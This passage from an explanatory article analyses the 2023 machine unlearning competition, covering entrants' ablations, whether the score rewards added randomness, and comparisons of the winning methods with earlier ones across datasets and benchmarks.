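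With Achour's repair phase, Kookmin improved slightly, but Fanchuan got worse and its results varied more from one estimate to the next. The organisers suspect that Fanchuan's rapid alternation between erasing and repairing makes it less stable when some batches move the model much further than others. They also gave Achour's method a plain cross-entropy loss. Its score fell by less than the margin of error, so it is not clear that the weighting helps even in the entry it came from. Because the swap experiment tried only one repair phase in two other methods, it mainly shows that the erasing and repair phases can depend on each other. Retuning after the swap might have improved Fanchuan's result.

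### Does the score reward forgetting or randomness?

Ahn and colleagues published the score of their method at each stage of its development, which gives some idea of why it worked.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.0496 |
| Reset layers chosen by Fisher information | 0.0486 |
| Reset layers chosen at random | 0.0617 |
| One cycle (about 10% reset, 2 epochs) | 0.0680 |
| Two cycles (about 20% reset, 4 epochs) | 0.0844 |
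| Three cycles (about 30% reset, 5 epochs) | 0.0856 |

Resetting random layers gave a clear improvement, but resetting the layers picked by Fisher information was no better than resetting none. This is unexpected, because Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a change in its parameters, which makes it a sensible way to find the layers that matter most. The difference between 0.0617 and 0.0486 is about four times the standard deviation the team reports for repeated runs of the baseline (0.0031). The difference between two cycles and three is well within that range.

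The team regards the cycles as the largest single improvement. A bigger reset doesn't explain the gain, because resetting 20% of the network in a single cycle scored only 0.0656. But two cycles also had twice as many training epochs as one, so it is unclear from the published scores how much of the gain came from repeating the reset and how much from the extra training.

They say Fisher information failed because it picks the same layers every time. Retrained models naturally differ from each other, but an algorithm that does nearly the same thing on all 512 runs from the single original model produces models that are too alike. A double-threshold attack can detect this.

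An invented example shows how severe the penalty can be. Suppose that, after the logit transformation, the retrained and unlearned models' outputs on one image both follow bell curves with a mean of 3, but the standard deviation is 1 for the retrained models and 0.2 for the unlearned ones. If a double-threshold attack uses cut-offs at 2.4 and 3.6, 99.7% of the unlearned models fall between the cut-offs but only 45% of the retrained ones do. A retrained model is then about 200 times as likely as an unlearned one to fall outside them, so ε is about ln 200 ≈ 5.3, and the image scores roughly 0.001 points out of 1.

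The entrants may have learned to add randomness instead of forgetting. The team said random selection beat Fisher information because it made the models more varied, and did not suggest that it removed more of the forget set's influence. Using a single original model makes this problem worse because the algorithm must supply all the variation, which is probably why the set-up underrated Fanchuan.

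There are good reasons to think the variation is legitimate, though. The definition of unlearning compares two distributions, including their spread as well as their means. In the example above, outputs five times too spread out would do exactly as badly as outputs five times too concentrated, so variation helps an algorithm only in the right amount and the right places. Some unlearning methods with formal guarantees also add noise, as the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues note, which helps hide any small remaining difference from retraining.

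The other ablations by Ahn and colleagues are also evidence that the kind of randomness matters. Randomly cropping the retain-set images, or blanking out parts of them, reduced the score to 0.00001. Adding a little random noise to the same images raised it from 0.0617 to 0.0653. In the organisers' most careful version of the test, where the unlearned models came from many different originals, Forget was still one of the two best entries on forgetting quality. If its random resets had only compensated for the use of a single original model, it should have lost its advantage in this version.

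Shibata and colleagues found something similar when they tested the leading entries on CIFAR-10. On an example image, the confidences of Fanchuan's models fell in a much narrower band than those of retrained models, and the method scored close to zero. Achour's noisy method produced a wide spread of confidences but also scored poorly. Varied outputs seem necessary for a good score, but they are not enough.

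The team's explanation for the Fisher result is also only one possibility. Resetting the most important layers does more damage to accuracy, which is part of the score, and five epochs or fewer may not repair that damage. Running both versions from many different original models would help settle this. If lack of variety was the problem, the layers chosen by Fisher information should do much better in that test.

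How much randomness an unlearning algorithm should add depends partly on what the attacker knows. If the algorithm is deterministic, an attacker who saved the original model's outputs before the deletion may be able to recognise the unlearned model. A deterministic algorithm has some protection against an attacker who never saw the original, because that attacker is also uncertain about how the original's training turned out.

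## Did the winners beat earlier methods, and do the gains hold elsewhere?

Beating the fine-tuning baseline only showed that an entry did better than a very simple method. To compare the entries with published research, Triantafillou and colleagues ran the seven they could reproduce against five earlier methods:

- NegGrad+ trains on both sets at once, raising the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
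- SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher. The new model learns to agree with it on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set.
- Random Label trains the model on the forget set with random labels, then repairs it on the retain set.
- SalUn is Random Label restricted to the weights that matter most for the forget set, judged by the size of their gradients.
- L1 Sparse fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.

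The comparison used the competition's network and face dataset, with a new random set of people to forget. It used the most careful version of the test, which makes ten independent estimates of F from 1,024 models of each kind.

Several entries beat the earlier methods on both forgetting quality (F) and the final score. Sebastian Oleszko's entry had the highest F, the Forget entry came second, and fine-tuning had the lowest. But Oleszko's entry lost the most when scores were adjusted for accuracy, perhaps because it resets 99% of the weights. A developer who cares much more about privacy than accuracy might still prefer it.

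The methods also differed in which kind of accuracy they lost. Kookmin's and Achour's entries kept high accuracy on the retain set but were less accurate on test images, so their repair phases may have overfitted to the retained faces. Forget had the opposite pattern. SCRUB kept both accuracies high but had a low F.

### Was the comparison fair?

The entrants had spent more than two months raising this score, whereas the earlier methods were designed with other measures in mind. The organisers acknowledge that this gave the entries a strong advantage. To offset it, they chose the earlier methods' settings using the final score itself. For most methods, they tried three values for each of three settings and scored each of the 27 combinations ten times, using 512 models of each kind. Such tuning would be impractical for most developers, but the organisers did not want the entries to win only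 because the earlier methods were badly tuned.

Tuning the earlier methods reduces the entrants' advantage but doesn't remove it, because entrants could redesign their algorithms after every score, while the organisers only adjusted numbers within published designs. For example, NegGrad+ has a setting, α, that balances the retain loss against the forget loss, and the search picked the highest value available, 0.99999. If α is the retain set's share of the weight, as values so close to 1 suggest, the forget set's share was one part in 100,000. The search also picked a single epoch at a learning rate of 0.001, the same as in the fine-tuning baseline. The tuned NegGrad+ was therefore almost the same as fine-tuning.

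This suggests that raising the loss on the forget set lowers the score at any noticeable strength, probably because it pushes the model's outputs away from those of retrained models. A redesigned NegGrad+, perhaps with some random resets, might still compete with the winners. The seven entries were also the best from more than 1,100 teams, and nobody has held a similar contest for variants of SCRUB.

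The comparison is good evidence that the leading entries do better on this score than the published versions of the earlier methods, but weaker evidence that the ideas behind the entries are better. The organisers also point out that the earlier methods may suit applications where another measure of forgetting is preferable or good enough.

### Simpler measures of forgetting

The organisers call the accuracy gap arguably the most common measure of forgetting in the literature. It is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set, so 0 is ideal. Retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly and fine-tuned ones 93.6%, a gap of 8 percentage points. If the original model's accuracy on the forget set was close to its 98.98% accuracy on all the training images, fine-tuning lowered it about 40% as much as retraining did.

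The organisers write that fine-tuning has the "lowest" gap, but they presumably meant the worst, since a low gap is good and they say in the same passage that fine-tuning does poorly on both measures. So the accuracy gap and F agree in this case.

For other methods, the accuracy gap and F often give different results, and several methods with similar gaps had very different values of F. One reason is that the gap compares averages over the whole forget set. Suppose that retrained models always classify one image correctly and another wrongly, and that unlearned models do the reverse. Both kinds of model are right half the time, so the gap is 0, yet an attacker could tell them apart from either image alone. The gap also ignores confidence, so a model that is 51% sure of the right age group counts the same as one that is 99% sure. A small accuracy gap alone is therefore weak evidence of forgetting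 in the competition's sense.

The organisers also tried a simple loss-based membership inference attack, much like the one in the practice notebook. Because the forget and test sets had different mixes of ages, they measured the gap between the attack's accuracy on unlearned models and its accuracy on retrained ones, using 500 models of each kind. The entries seemed to beat fine-tuning on this measure too, though they ranked differently than on F. The margins of error were too wide for the organisers to draw a firm conclusion.

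### The hardest images

Some images defeated every method, but otherwise different methods failed on different images. The hardest images for the two entries with the highest F, Oleszko's and Forget, were largely different. L1 Sparse, SalUn and Random Label each had a cluster of images with a high ε that Oleszko's method did better on. Unlike the other leading entries, Forget left very few images with an ε above 4, so it could be the better choice for a developer who worries about the worst-protected people.

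Cadet and colleagues also found that most methods failed on some images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A simple attack correctly identified some forgotten images in all ten repetitions of the experiment for 13 of the 18 methods they tested. But it also identified 10% of the forget set in all ten repetitions with retrained models, which had been trained without those images. This kind of attack classifies some images as training data whether or not the model was trained on them, a problem that F avoids.

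### Transfer to handwriting

The organisers next tested how well the methods worked on a second dataset, FEMNIST, with little or no adjustment. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, grouped by writer, so a writer can ask to be forgotten as a person in a photograph can. The organisers cut the dataset to 30,400 images, the size of their face dataset, and kept each writer's images together. The forget set had 467 images and the retain set 23,853. The network was again a ResNet-18, but it needed 120 training epochs instead of 30.

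Each method was tested both with its settings from the face task and after light tuning, which tried three values for each of three settings. Only some of the entries beat the earlier methods. Oleszko's was by far the best with the face-task settings and remained one of the strongest after tuning, perhaps because it is so simple. Random Label did notably well after light tuning and overtook some of the entries.

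The organisers varied three learning rates for Fanchuan, the competition's winner, and found no combination that worked well. This is consistent with its poor result on CIFAR-10 in tests by Shibata and colleagues. The loss weights in Achour's entry assume ten classes and the age mix of the face dataset, so the organisers had to replace the weighted loss with ordinary cross-entropy to run it.

The organisers warn against reading these results as a ranking of what the methods can achieve, because more extensive tuning might change the order. Their own search supports this. The best values for all three settings of the Amnesiacs' entry, and for two of the three settings of Achour's, were the highest the organisers tried, so even higher values might have worked better. However, the experiment was a fairly easy test of how readily a method transfers, because the organisers deliberately made the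 new task resemble the old one. A method that failed here would probably need careful tuning on most new problems.

### Eighteen methods on five datasets

Cadet and colleagues ran a much broader test. They compared 18 methods, including those of the top seven teams, in an evaluation involving more than 100,000 models. The five datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs), UTKFace (faces labelled by age), one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They used ResNet-18 on all five and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on all but UTKFace, which made nine combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they searched 300 settings per method and then ran the best settings on ten original models. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images.

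They used two main measures. The first adds up the gaps between a method's accuracy and the retrained model's on the retain, forget and test sets. The second is the failure rate of a simple attack based on the model's losses. For each measure and combination, they sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups. The table shows how many times out of nine each of the main methods was in the best group.

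| Method | Place in 2023 | Name in the benchmark | Accuracy like retraining | Resistance to the simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kookmin | 2 | MSG | 8 | 9 |
| toshi_k and marvelworld | 5 | CT | 7 | 9 |
| Achour | 3 | CFW | 7 | 7 |
| Amnesiacs | 6 | KDE | 7 | 7 |
| Oleszko | 4 | PRMQ | 7 | 6 |
| Fanchuan | 1 | FCS | 6 | 5 |
| Sun | 7 | RNI | 2 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | – | FT | 8 | 6 |
| SalUn | – | SalUN | 6 | 6 |
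| Random labels, redrawn each epoch | – | SRL | 5 | 6 |
| NegGrad+ | – | NG+ | 5 | 5 |
| SCRUB | – | SCRUB | 4 | 5 |

None of the other six methods was in the best group more than four times on either measure. CT is the filter-flipping half of the fifth-placed entry. The organisers left that entry out of their own comparison, so they may have missed one of the strongest methods.

Fanchuan did worse than fine-tuning on both measures. On UTKFace, the task most like the competition's, its models classified 90% of the retain set and 70% of the test set correctly, compared with 100% and 76% for retrained models, which fine-tuning almost matched. Kookmin's method was the most consistent overall, but it had one bad result, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where its test accuracy was 38%, compared with 55% for retraining. The simple attack still did no better than guessing there, so resisting that attack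 is not enough to show that a model behaves like a retrained one.

Fine-tuning looks much better in this benchmark than in the competition, where about 40% of the leaderboard beat it. Different measures probably explain much of the gap. Cadet and colleagues chose every method's settings to match the retrained model's accuracy and defeat the simple attack, and neither test is as demanding as F.

They therefore also applied U-LiRA, the stronger per-example attack, to the best performers. They ran this test only on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, unlearning 640 models per method (64 original models with ten forget sets each). They concluded that MSG and CT resisted the attack, but did not conclude the same about fine-tuning, which they had considered a strong candidate before the test. CT was also the fastest of the leading methods, averaging nearly 11 times the speed of retraining with ResNet-18,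 while MSG ran about five times as fast as retraining.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 23 methods, including Fanchuan's, MSG and CT, in six scenarios. These included forgetting a whole class, forgetting the images with the lowest or highest loss, and removing the effects of deliberately poisoned data. Even competition winners were inconsistent across scenarios. The study kept each method's original settings, which may explain some of the inconsistency, but not all of Fanchuan's, since that method was also unreliable after Cadet and colleagues tuned it extensively.

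### A successor to the second-place entry

Lee and colleagues at Kookmin University later published a method called WIG (weight initialization based on gradient similarity), which was probably developed from the second-place entry. The two share a central idea, and the initials in the team's Kaggle name, LD&BGW&KJH, fit three of the paper's five authors.

For each weight, WIG fits one bell curve to the weight's gradients on the forget set and another to its gradients on the full training set. It then calculates how much the two curves overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The algorithm resets the weights with the most overlap in each layer, often 30% or 40% of them, and then trains the model on the retain set. Unlike the competition entry's simple subtraction, the overlap calculation accounts for how much the gradients vary from batch to batch.

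Lee and colleagues scored WIG and several older methods with Kaggle's submission system, averaging ten runs of each. WIG scored 0.087, SalUn 0.063, fine-tuning 0.061, SCRUB 0.060 and NegGrad 0.045, with standard deviations of 0.002 or 0.003. None of the older methods clearly beat fine-tuning, which supports the organisers' finding that earlier methods do poorly on this score. But the comparison included no competition entries, so it does not show whether WIG improves on the method that came second.

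In a separate test, the U-LiRA attack was right 59.56% of the time for WIG, 75.46% for fine-tuning and 81.64% for SalUn, where 50% is ideal. WIG's models were better protected than SalUn's but less accurate, classifying 81.5% of the test images correctly compared with 86.7%.

Lee and colleagues argue that many unlearning methods overfit to one property of a model's output. Training on random labels lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, but may not make its predictions as uncertain as they would be on unseen images. An attacker can then use entropy instead. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they measured how far each attack's success rate on unlearned models differed from its rate on retrained ones. For SalUn, the difference was 0.3 percentage points when the attack used loss, but 7.4 when it used entropy and 5.8 when it used confidence. For WIG, the differences were 2.8, 1.4 and 3.0.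 WIG's average, which also counted the accuracy gap, was only slightly better than SalUn's (3.20 against 3.58), but none of its differences was as large as SalUn's on entropy or confidence.

The same argument applies to the competition, because F depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct age group. An unlearned model could match retrained ones on that probability but divide the rest quite differently among the other nine groups, and its score would not change. Lee and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order on Kaggle as under confidence-based attacks, as one would expect if the score mainly tests confidence.

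*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a later unlearning contest for language models, used no retrained models in its scoring. The score averaged three results: a combined measure of what the model could still reproduce or answer from the forget and retain sets, how close a membership inference attack came to random guessing, and accuracy on a general knowledge test.
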